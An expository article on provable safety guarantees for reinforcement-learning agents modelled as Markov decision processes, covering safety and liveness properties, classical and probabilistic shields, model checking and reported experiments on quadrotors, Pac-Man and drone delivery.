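# Provable safety properties for agents modelled as Markov decision processes

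## Markov decision processes and the parts of a safety guarantee

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an uncertain world. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The model dates from operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Economists, ecologists and engineers use it for planning, and it is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

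Every part of an MDP has an exact definition, so a claim about the safety of an agent inside one can be a theorem. The claim "this robot will never fall down the stairs" can't be proved until someone specifies the robot, the stairs and the possible movements. Once these are specified as an MDP, the claim is either true or false of the model, and a proof can settle which. How far the result applies outside the model depends on how well the model fits the world.

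### The model

An MDP has five components, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions, and A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, which always has at least one member.
- P is the transition function: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
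- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) first defines the MDP without the reward function R and discount factor γ, and adds them only when it introduces reward maximisation. The agent's actions and the transition probabilities P alone determine which states it can reach and with what probability, so rewards affect safety only by influencing what the agent does.

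A robot has to reach the far side of a building site. It can take a longer, risk-free route or cross a narrow ledge, either slowly or fast.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Long way | 6 | Arrived (probability 1) |
| Start | Go to ledge | 0 | Ledge (probability 1) |
| Ledge | Slow | 8 | Arrived (0.99) or broken (0.01) |
| Ledge | Fast | 10 | Arrived (0.90) or broken (0.10) |

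"Arrived" and "broken" are absorbing states, which the robot never leaves once it enters them. Each has a single action, staying put, with reward 0. The robot receives the reward for an action whatever the outcome, so it collects 10 for crossing fast even if it breaks on the way. There is no penalty for breaking, so the robot's reward is separate from its safety.

The probability of breaking in a fast crossing is 0.10 whatever the robot did earlier. This is the Markov assumption, and it is easy to violate by accident. Suppose that every fast crossing loosens a wheel, and that a robot that has already made three breaks with probability 0.30 on the next one. If the state records only the robot's position, two robots at the same spot can face different risks, and no single number in P is right for both. Adding the wheel's condition to the state fixes this. Satisfying the assumption is therefore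 mostly up to the modeller, who has to include in the state everything from the past that still affects the probabilities. This can make the model much larger, since ten levels of wear can turn four states into forty.

Proofs usually also assume that the agent can observe the whole state to a bounded precision and that the transition function does not change over time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states both assumptions. An agent that sees only part of the state needs a different model, the partially observable MDP.

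### Policies and value

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it assigns each available action a probability that depends on the whole history of states and actions so far. A policy is memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the present state. A robot that makes its trip every day, and takes the ledge only if it went the long way the day before, follows a history-dependent policy.

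A memoryless policy settles all the agent's choices, and only chance is left. The MDP then turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities:

P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The probability that the chain moves to s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to s′. If the robot goes to the ledge with probability p and, once there, moves fast with probability q, the chain reaches "broken" with probability p(0.01 + 0.09q). A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to go to the ledge (p = 0.5) and always crosses slowly (q = 0) breaks with probability 0.005. A history-dependent policy also gives every possible course of events a definite probability, but the chain then has to run over histories instead of states.

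The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards is finite. If γ = 1, the sum can grow without limit unless the agent eventually stops receiving rewards, as the robot does after at most two moves.

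With γ = 1, the robot's value from the start is 6(1 − p) + p(8 + 2q). The coin-tossing robot gets 7. The optimum is 10, and the only policy that reaches it is to go to the ledge and move fast, which is also the policy under which the robot breaks most often. A lower discount factor makes the ledge less attractive, because its reward comes one step later than the reward for the long, safe route. Fast crossing is worth 10γ at the start, so below γ = 0.6 the optimal robot takes the safe route. An agent needs no memory to maximise reward in a finite MDP, because some memoryless policy is always optimal, but it may need memory to meet a safety requirement.

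### Safety and liveness

The word "safety" has a technical sense older than its use in machine learning. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He later described the two as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. For example, it is a safety property that a robot never breaks and a liveness property that it eventually arrives.

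Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the division exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, namely the runs that satisfy it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Goodall and colleagues use the term "bad prefix" for such a beginning. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, so that it is never too late. (The definitions range over all sequences of states one can write down, including those that a particular model rules out, such as a broken robot that arrives after all.)

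Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The robot arrives" is liveness because no finite wait refutes it, but "the robot arrives within ten steps" is safety because ten steps without arrival violate it, whatever happens next. Many ordinary requirements combine the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot arrives without breaking" splits into "it never breaks before it arrives" and "it arrives". The split matters in practice because a robot can meet safety requirements without doing anything useful. If it had a "wait" action, it could satisfy every safety requirement about the ledge by waiting at the start forever, but it would never arrive.

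Safety and liveness also need different proofs. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity, such as the number of steps left, that keeps falling as the system runs but cannot fall forever. For safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages n always lies between 0 and b. The two processes can take their steps in far too many orders to test, so Lamport attached a condition to each point of the two programs and checked that the conditions hold at the start and that every step preserves them. By induction, they always hold. Krasowski and colleagues use the same induction for an agent in an MDP. If the starting state is safe, and each verified action leads only to safe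 states that again offer a verified action, then a safe course exists to the end of the run.

Some safety properties depend on the order of events, so no single state is bad in itself. For example, a rule might forbid a robot from visiting a ledge twice without an inspection in between. Standing on the ledge then breaks the rule only if the robot has visited before and there has been no inspection since. Goodall and colleagues handle such rules with a monitor, a small finite machine that tracks the run and moves into an absorbing "violated" state as soon as a bad prefix occurs. They then pair each state of the MDP with a state of the monitor. The probability that a policy obeys the rule equals 1 minus the probability that the paired process reaches "violated", so proofs about avoiding bad states also apply to these rules. Their result holds for properties in the safety fragment of linear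 temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the paired model, a memoryless policy can again be as safe as any, because the monitor's state records the history that the rule depends on.

"The robot breaks with probability at most 0.05" is a statement about all possible runs taken together. It does not classify single runs as good or bad, and no single run can refute it, whether or not the robot breaks. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) defines safety and liveness for fully probabilistic systems, where no choices remain open, and leaves the extension to MDPs as future work. The usual approach for MDPs is simpler: keep the safety property as a statement about single runs and specify separately how often it may fail.

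### The four parts of a guarantee

Put together, a safety guarantee for an MDP typically has this form:

For every policy π in Π, the probability that a run of π in M satisfies φ is at least 1 − ν.

M is the model, φ the safety property, Π the set of policies the guarantee covers, and ν the safety threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability of failure. For the robot, one true statement of this form is "In the model above, under every policy that never moves the robot fast, it gets through one trip without breaking with probability at least 0.99."

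A change in any of the four parts can make the guarantee false. If rain makes the ledge slippery and a slow crossing breaks the robot with probability 0.04, the model is wrong and the bound fails. If the property covers a hundred slow trips instead of one, the robot survives them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the set of policies includes fast crossing, the risk in one trip rises to 0.10. If the threshold is 0.005, the risk exceeds it even when the robot always crosses slowly. People who disagree about whether an agent is "provably safe" often have a different model, property, set of policies or threshold in mind.

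A safety guarantee depends largely on the model of the environment. Goodall and colleagues tie the strength of a guarantee to what one knows about the environment. Exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics supports absolute guarantees, or probabilistic ones with concrete numbers. A deliberately pessimistic model supports worst-case guarantees. A model learned from data supports only claims that hold with high confidence, or that agree with past experience. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be "conformant", meaning that it allows at least every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. It may leave out the rest, which often makes it far simpler than the full MDP. They consider provably safe reinforcement learning inapplicable where no such model is available.

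Designers sometimes weaken a safety property so that they can prove it. No car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision, since another driver may hit it while it is standing still. Researchers in autonomous driving therefore often prove "legal" safety, which, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, excludes accidents that other road users make inevitable. The theorem is sound, but it does not guarantee that passengers will not be hurt.

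An allowance of ν = 0 gives a hard guarantee, and any larger ν gives a probabilistic one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish both from soft constraints, which discourage unsafe behaviour through the training objective and come with no formal guarantee. Soft methods do have the advantage of needing no explicit model.

An allowance for chance differs from an allowance for error. The robot's 0.01 probability of breaking is due to chance, and remains even if one knows the ledge perfectly. Error arises when one has to estimate that probability. After a hundred slow crossings without a break, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of breaking is below about 0.03. A guarantee based on data therefore needs both a bound and a level of confidence in it. Such claims are usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

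### Which policies a guarantee covers

Guarantees differ most in the set Π, and four choices of it account for most of the theory.

The narrowest guarantee covers a single policy. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, for which one can compute the probability of reaching a bad state. For a robot that always crosses slowly, this probability is 0.01. The result no longer applies once the robot is retrained, and it does not cover what happened while the robot was learning. Krasowski and colleagues therefore exclude methods that only verify a finished policy from their survey, reserving "provably safe" for methods whose guarantees hold during both training and operation.

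Other guarantees cover every policy that passes through a filter. One such filter is a shield, which sits between the agent and the environment and blocks or replaces actions that are unsafe in the model. If a shield blocks the fast crossing, the robot breaks with probability at most 0.01 per trip, whatever policy it follows. This holds even if the policy comes from a neural network that nobody understands, changes from day to day, or is designed to break the robot. The guarantee requires knowledge of the ledge but not of the agent.

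A guarantee can also cover every optimal policy for some reward function, so that safety follows from the agent's pursuit of reward. If the designers subtract a penalty c whenever the robot breaks, slow crossing is worth 8 − 0.01c and fast crossing 10 − 0.10c, against 6 for the long way. Below c ≈ 22 the optimal robot still crosses fast, between about 22 and 200 it crosses slowly, and above 200, under every optimal policy, the robot takes the long way and never breaks. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a useful theorem should also cover near-optimal policies. With c = 300, a robot whose value falls short of the optimum by at most 0.5 breaks with probability at most 0.005. The weakness of such a guarantee is that it does not cover a robot that pursues some other reward or pursues this one badly.

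Lastly, a guarantee can cover a learning algorithm over its whole run, including the early period when the agent knows little. A learning algorithm is a history-dependent policy, since what it does next depends on everything it has seen. The algorithm must work in every MDP from some class, because the agent does not know which one it is in. This is hard to achieve. A robot that does not know how dangerous fast crossing is, and sets out to try it ten times, has a 65 per cent chance of breaking before it finishes. Approaches that look good at the end of training can be poor by this standard. Goodall and colleagues report that methods which adjust a penalty during learning often violate their constraint many times in the process.

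The proofs come from two traditions. The first, formal verification and control theory, extends from Lamport's invariants to shields. It treats the agent as a source of actions and focuses on modelling its surroundings. The second, the theory of goal-directed agents, starts from what the agent maximises and derives what it will do, such as whether it would let people switch it off. A shield on the ledge works even if the robot's reward function rewards it for breaking. Without a shield, a penalty for breaking also works, provided that the robot maximises the reward its designers wrote down.

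## Never reaching a bad state

The strictest safety threshold is ν = 0. A policy is absolutely safe if it reaches a bad state with probability zero, or equivalently, if none of its possible runs contains a bad state. These conditions are equivalent because any run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and the product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive. A policy is therefore not absolutely safe if an accident is possible, however unlikely. For example, a robot that always crosses the ledge slowly has a 0.01 probability of breaking, so its policy is not absolutely safe.

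### Working backwards from the bad states

It isn't enough to avoid the actions that can break the robot at once. Going to the ledge can't break it, but every action on the ledge can. The standard algorithm therefore works backwards:

1. Mark every bad state as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state as dangerous if each of its actions has at least one possible next state that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.

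The states left unmarked are the safe states. In a safe state, an action is safe if all its possible next states are safe.

In the robot example, the algorithm starts by marking "broken". The first pass marks the ledge, because both the slow and the fast crossing can end in "broken". It leaves "arrived" unmarked because the robot stays there, and the start unmarked because the long way leads only to "arrived". The second pass marks nothing new, since the long way still avoids every marked state, so the algorithm stops. Going to the ledge now leads to a marked state, so the long way is the only safe action at the start. An absolutely safe robot can therefore earn at most 6, compared with 8 for a slow crossing and 10 for a fast one.

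If a one-way tunnel led to the ledge, the second pass would mark the tunnel too. Every pass except the last marks at least one new state, so the algorithm always finishes in a finite model.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the same computation as a game. The game ignores the MDP's probabilities and lets an opponent choose among the possible outcomes of each action. A state is dangerous if the opponent can force an accident from it whatever the agent does, and the safe states form the agent's "winning region". In the review's example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in a wind, and one cell is dangerous because the wind can blow the drone into a building whether it flies north or east. Computing the winning region takes time linear in the size of the graph of states and transitions.

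The algorithm may also mark the start. This would happen if a landslide closed the long way, because the robot could then only go to the ledge and nothing could keep it absolutely safe. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

### From safe states to a shield

A shield uses the list of safe actions to filter the agent's choices. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice, and returns the choice that the system carries out. Each choice gives a probability to every action. The classical shield, which enforces ν = 0, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last is unsafe, the shield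 changes these to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Similarly, a robot that tosses a coin between the two routes will always take the long one. If the agent picks only unsafe actions, the shield draws one of the safe ones at random.

A filter of this kind is a post-shield, because it acts after the agent has chosen. A pre-shield acts first and gives the agent a list of safe actions. Heck and colleagues show how to build either one from the other, so the difference matters less for safety than for learning. With a pre-shield, the learner keeps the final decision, and several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any learner, but it can slow exploration. It can also cause the agent to pick one action and receive the reward for another. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. If the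 algorithm ranks its actions, the shield can also substitute the agent's second choice.

The shield also needs a rule for dangerous states, in case something outside the model puts the agent in one. If a builder puts the robot on the ledge, no action is absolutely safe. The definition used by Heck and colleagues then permits only the actions that minimize the probability of an accident, which here means crossing slowly. Alternatively, the shield can use a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

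### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules concern the order of events. A monitor turns them into rules about states, which the algorithm can handle. Take again the rule that the robot may not cross a ledge twice without an inspection in between, and suppose the ledge is sturdy, so that breaking the rule is the only danger. The monitor is an automaton with three states. It starts in "inspected". A crossing moves it to "due", and an inspection moves it back. A crossing while it is in "due" moves it to "violated", where it stays.

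The algorithm then runs on pairs of a position and an automaton state, and every pair that contains "violated" is bad. Suppose the only inspection station is on the near side, and the robot can only cross back from the far side. The first pass marks the pair "far side, due" as unsafe, since crossing back breaks the rule. The pair "near side, inspected" remains safe because the robot can always have another inspection, but crossing from there is unsafe because it leads to "far side, due". The shield therefore blocks even the first crossing, which breaks no rule itself. If the builders add an inspection station on the far side, "far side, due" becomes safe. The shield then permits a crossing when the automaton is in "inspected" and blocks it when the automaton is in "due".

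Tracking the history makes the model larger. For example, a rule that a drone must arrive within 30 minutes requires a clock, so the model needs a separate state for each combination of position and clock reading. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to check a rule can grow exponentially with the length of the logical formula that expresses it.

### Why blocking single actions is enough

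The shield checks one action at a time, but its guarantee covers the whole run. Heck and colleagues state two theorems about the classical shield and credit both to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). By the safety theorem, the shield makes every policy absolutely safe. By the permissiveness theorem, it leaves every policy that is already absolutely safe unchanged. Both theorems assume that the initial state is safe.

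The safety theorem follows by induction. Every safe state has at least one safe action, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked it. The shield allows only safe actions, and every possible result of a safe action is a safe state. A robot that starts in a safe state is therefore in a safe state after every step. No safe state is bad, so the robot never enters a bad state. "The robot is in a safe state" is an invariant in Lamport's sense.

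To prove the permissiveness theorem, suppose the shield interferes with a policy, and consider the first time it does so. The policy was about to take, with positive probability, an action that could lead to a dangerous state. Say the algorithm marked that state on pass k. Every action there could lead to a state marked by pass k − 1, every action in that state could lead to one marked earlier still, and so on down to the bad states. So once the policy enters the dangerous state, it has a positive probability of reaching a bad state within k steps, whatever actions it takes. The shield therefore interferes only with policies that would not be absolutely safe without it.

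Together, the two theorems rule out a better classical shield, because a more permissive one would let some unsafe policy through and a stricter one would obstruct a safe policy. The best absolutely safe policy also remains available to a learner. Könighofer and colleagues add that learning algorithms that converge on an MDP still converge with a shield that doesn't change over time, since the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

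The theorems cover only safety and don't ensure that the agent gets anything done. A shield can help a little by treating states from which the goal is unreachable as bad, so that a drone, for example, doesn't drain its battery on the way. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this is enough under certain assumptions about the agent, such as that it eventually tries every permitted action.

### What the model has to get right

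The algorithm and the proofs depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If rain raises the probability of breaking in a slow crossing from 0.01 to 0.04, the shield and its guarantee stay the same. This makes absolute safety attractive when there is too little data to estimate probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues recommend treating the environment as an opponent in that case.

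The safety theorem applies to the real robot only if the model includes every transition that can happen. It no longer applies if the model omits one, such as a transition caused by a loose manhole cover on the long way. If the model includes a transition that can't happen, the shield may block more actions than necessary, but the robot stays safe. Errors in perception can also make the theorem inapplicable. A shield can keep a car out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that the car's vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield built on a model learned from data also inherits any errors in that model.

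The main practical obstacle is the size of the model, even when it leaves out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Continuous systems are harder, since nobody can list their states one by one. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that one method for these systems, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond four state dimensions.

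### A comparison of three ways to intervene

Krasowski and colleagues also compared three kinds of intervention on two continuous control tasks. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller. Action projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. Action masking is the pre-shield, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions. The agent balances an inverted pendulum in one task and, in the other, holds a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while bounded random disturbances push it.

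They replaced the backward marking with a computed region in which a controller can always keep the system, whatever the disturbance. They accepted an action only if all its possible results lay inside the region. This check may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, so the safety theorem still holds but the permissiveness theorem does not. All three methods used the same region, so the comparison is fair.

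The team trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The table shows the mean rewards of three of them over 30 episodes of the quadrotor task after training. Values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are widely used learning algorithms. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

| Algorithm | No shield | Violation rate without shield | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
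|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

The violation rate was zero throughout with all three methods, as the theorem requires. A shield also greatly increased the reward for two of the three algorithms. The third, discrete PPO, learned to fly safely without a shield and received slightly more reward that way, although Krasowski and colleagues saw violations during training.

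Replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, but projection beat it for continuous PPO and masking beat it for TD3. The standard deviations, up to 0.16, are often as large as the gaps between methods. Implementation also matters, since small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, and the team's version of masking for continuous actions works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the space of all actions. The team says that two stabilisation tasks are too few for firm conclusions about which approach is most promising.

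After an intervention, the learner can record either the action it chose or the one actually executed. Recording the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues advise, badly hurt discrete PPO under action replacement. Its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the share of steps on which the shield intervened rose from 0.02 to 0.82. PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current policy, and the replacement actions do not. TD3, which can learn from any policy's actions, did about equally well either way (−0.18 and −0.19). Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the executed action only for algorithms that, like TD3, can learn from any policy's actions. On average, the best results came from recording the agent's own action and subtracting a small penalty whenever the shield intervened.

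### When a tiny risk forbids nearly everything

The main objection to classical shields is that they treat a remote possibility like a certainty. If the long way also carried a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking the robot, the algorithm would mark the start as unsafe, and no absolutely safe policy would exist. This problem is common in practice because sensor failures, gusts of wind and other people's mistakes all have some small probability.

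Heck and colleagues measured how much the classical shield blocks in four models, each of which has a policy with zero risk. In each model, they tested a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acts at random. The table shows the share of actions that the shield allowed.

| Model | Greedy | Timid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit (15 states) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
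| Power management (797 states) | 77.1% | 98.1% | 79.8% |
| Drone delivery (1,859 states) | 20.7% | 55.4% | 72.2% |
| Drone delivery (about 87,000 states) | 16.0% | 98.7% | 76.2% |

The objection clearly holds in the corridor, where the shield blocked 98 per cent of the actions that even the timid agent chose. Without a shield, that agent had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling into the pit. In the larger drone model, the shield hardly affected a timid agent. These shares overstate the interference in one respect, because an agent that learns with a shield in place can stop choosing actions that the shield will block.

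Lost reward is a better measure of how much a strict shield hinders an agent. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package past buildings while the wind blows it off course with a probability of 5 per cent per move. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With a shield that allowed no risk, it flew all the way around a building and earned less than with shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent. It also learned faster with these more tolerant shields. In a second demonstration, the drone had to avoid another drone, which the shield treated as trying to hit it. With the strict shield, the drone never crashed, earned about the same reward as an unshielded one and learned in a fraction of the time. Absolute safety therefore loses much more reward when every good route carries some risk than when a good route without any risk exists.

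Defenders of classical shields can reply that the objection is to the requirement of zero risk. By the permissiveness theorem, the shield blocks nothing that a zero-risk policy would do, so anyone who finds it too cautious must want to accept some risk. Requiring zero risk also avoids the small risks per trip that add up over many trips. When failure would be disastrous and opportunities for it are frequent, this may be worth a long detour.

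Another reply is to leave the remotest possibilities out of the model. Krasowski and colleagues point out that hard guarantees are generally unachievable if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, and their quadrotor is provably safe only because they capped the disturbance. A stronger gust is still possible, but the proof assumes it won't happen, so no threshold limits its risk and users of the system may overlook it. It is often more honest to keep the unlikely event in the model, give it a probability and decide how much risk to accept, although a shield that allows some risk can't always satisfy both theorems.

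## Keeping the probability of a bad state below a threshold

When every good route carries some risk, designers can raise the safety threshold ν above 0. A policy π is then safe if

Pr^π(a run ever reaches a bad state) ≤ ν

where the probability covers all the runs that π can produce from the initial state. For the robot on the building site, a threshold of 0.05 permits crossing slowly every time (0.01) and forbids crossing fast every time (0.10). It also permits a mixture. A robot that goes to the ledge and then moves fast with probability 4/9 breaks with probability 0.01 + 0.09 × 4/9 = 0.05. With γ = 1 it earns 8.89 on average, the most that any policy can earn within the threshold. The best safe policy may therefore have to toss a coin, which is never necessary when reward is the only concern.

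The definition has no discounting, so a late accident counts as much as an early one. A robot that has to cross slowly every day forever will eventually break with probability 1, so no threshold below 1 is achievable. The requirement makes sense only if runs end, the risk dies out, or the requirement has a time limit, such as "within 100 steps".

V_min(s) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s under any policy, and V_max(s) is the highest. On the building site, V_min is 0 at the start and 0.01 on the ledge, and V_max is 0.10 at both. If V_min at the initial state exceeds ν, no policy is safe. If V_max at the initial state is at most ν, every policy is safe and no shield is needed.

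### Stating and checking the requirement

Engineers usually write such requirements in a probabilistic temporal logic, which adds bounds on probability to an ordinary temporal logic. Two formulas in one such logic, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), are:

- P≤0.05 [ F broken ]
- P≥0.98 [ ¬broken U≤2 arrived ]

F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula with F requires a probability of at most 0.05 that the robot ever breaks. The formula with U requires a probability of at least 0.98 that the robot arrives within two steps without breaking first.

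In an MDP, a formula of this kind is true of a state if it holds under every policy. Both formulas are false at the start of the building site, because a robot that crosses fast breaks with probability 0.10 and arrives with probability 0.90. If a shield blocks the fast crossing, both become true, because the robot then breaks with probability at most 0.01 and arrives with probability at least 0.99.

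A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and works out whether the formula holds. PRISM, an open-source tool from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, does this for MDPs, and so does a newer tool called Storm. The core of the calculation is an equation for each state that is not bad:

V_min(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′)

Bad states have the value 1. V_max satisfies the same equation with a maximum in place of the minimum. The equations can have several solutions, because any number satisfies them for a state that only leads back to itself. The correct solution is the smallest one.

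Value iteration starts with a value of 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. After n rounds, a state's value is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. The values therefore approach the answer from below, so stopping early can underestimate the risk. Suppose the ledge is icy, and at each step the robot slides off with probability 0.01, reaches the far side with probability 0.04 and otherwise stays where it is. Its true risk is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Value iteration gives 0.08 after 10 rounds and 0.185 after 50, so stopping after 10 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the robot meets a threshold of 0.1.

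*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses newer versions of the method that also give an upper bound. One of them, interval iteration, adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. For the icy ledge, the two sequences have reached 0.199 and 0.205 after 100 rounds, and a cautious designer uses the higher figure.

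Linear programming can compute the exact minimum probability of reaching a bad state from each state s. The variable x(s) represents this probability. It is set to 1 in bad states and 0 in states where some policy has no risk, which the backward marking behind the classical shield identifies. The program maximizes the sum of the variables, subject to x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) for every action a. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it inefficient in practice and prefer value iteration.

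For either method, the main difficulty is the size of the model. Storm needed less than a second to compute V_min for each of the four models in the experiments by Heck and colleagues, the largest of which has about 87,000 states. A single Pac-Man maze is far larger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) estimated that one has roughly 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may or may not have been eaten. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so they can be left out, which leaves about 10¹² states. The team made the problem tractable by looking only ten steps ahead, treating each ghost separately and solving many small models of about a million states each. The largest maze took 269,426 model-checking runs and about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

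### Comparing each action with the safest one

Once V_min is available, the obvious way to build a shield is to block actions that are much riskier than they need to be. This is the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues. The value of an action is the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking it. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits an action if

δ × (value of the action) ≤ (value of the safest action)

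With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

Because the shield compares risks by their ratio, when a risk-free action exists and δ is above 0, it blocks every risky action, just as the classical shield does. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which compares risks by their difference.

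A more serious problem is that acceptable risks add up. For example, a robot might travel along a corridor with two junctions and a faulty gate at the end. At each junction, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut that breaks it with probability 0.1. The gate then breaks it with probability 0.1, whatever the robot does. The structure and numbers, including the threshold of ν = 0.2, come from an example by Heck and colleagues.

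| Shortcuts taken | Probability of breaking | Safe at ν = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Yes |
| One | 0.19 | Yes |
| Two | 0.271 | No |

At both junctions, the detour has a value of 0.1 and the shortcut a value of 0.19, because each value assumes that the robot takes no shortcuts afterwards. A δ-shield permits the shortcut if δ is at most about 0.53. With δ = 0.5 it permits both shortcuts, and taking both raises the robot's risk to 0.271. With δ = 0.6 it permits neither, although taking one would keep the risk below the threshold. No value of δ permits exactly one, because the shield applies the same test at each junction regardless of what the robot did before. In a corridor with ten junctions, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow the risk to reach 0.69.

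Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that each action's value assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, so a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely. They also mention a stricter method that judges an action by the worst possible behaviour afterwards and compares the result with a fixed limit. This would give a guarantee, but it might leave the agent without any permitted action.

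The δ-shield still helped a lot in their Pac-Man experiments. They trained a simple learning agent for 300 games per maze. The agent gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Mean score, no shield | Mean score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
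| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but with four ghosts the agent never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield looking ten steps ahead can't prevent three or four ghosts from gradually surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. These are good results for a heuristic and may be enough for a designer who only wants fewer accidents during training, but they don't bound the probability of an accident.

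### Why no shield satisfies both theorems

The classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield does both.

A fair coin sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe button, which ends the run without harm, and a fatal button, which breaks the robot for certain. The states are the start, the two rooms, "finished" and "broken". With ν = 0.5, three of the four policies that don't randomise are safe:

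| Left room | Right room | Probability of breaking | Safe at ν = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe button | Safe button | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal button | Safe button | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe button | Fatal button | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal button | Fatal button | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. The policies "fatal on the left, safe on the right" and "safe on the left, fatal on the right" are both safe, so the shield must allow the fatal button in each room. It therefore never interferes with a robot that would press the fatal button in both rooms, and this robot breaks with probability 1. Any shield that prevents this must block the fatal button in at least one room at least some of the time, so it obstructs a safe policy.

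For other thresholds ν, Heck and colleagues adjust the random first step so that the total risk is at most ν exactly when the risk from the two rooms is at most 0.5.

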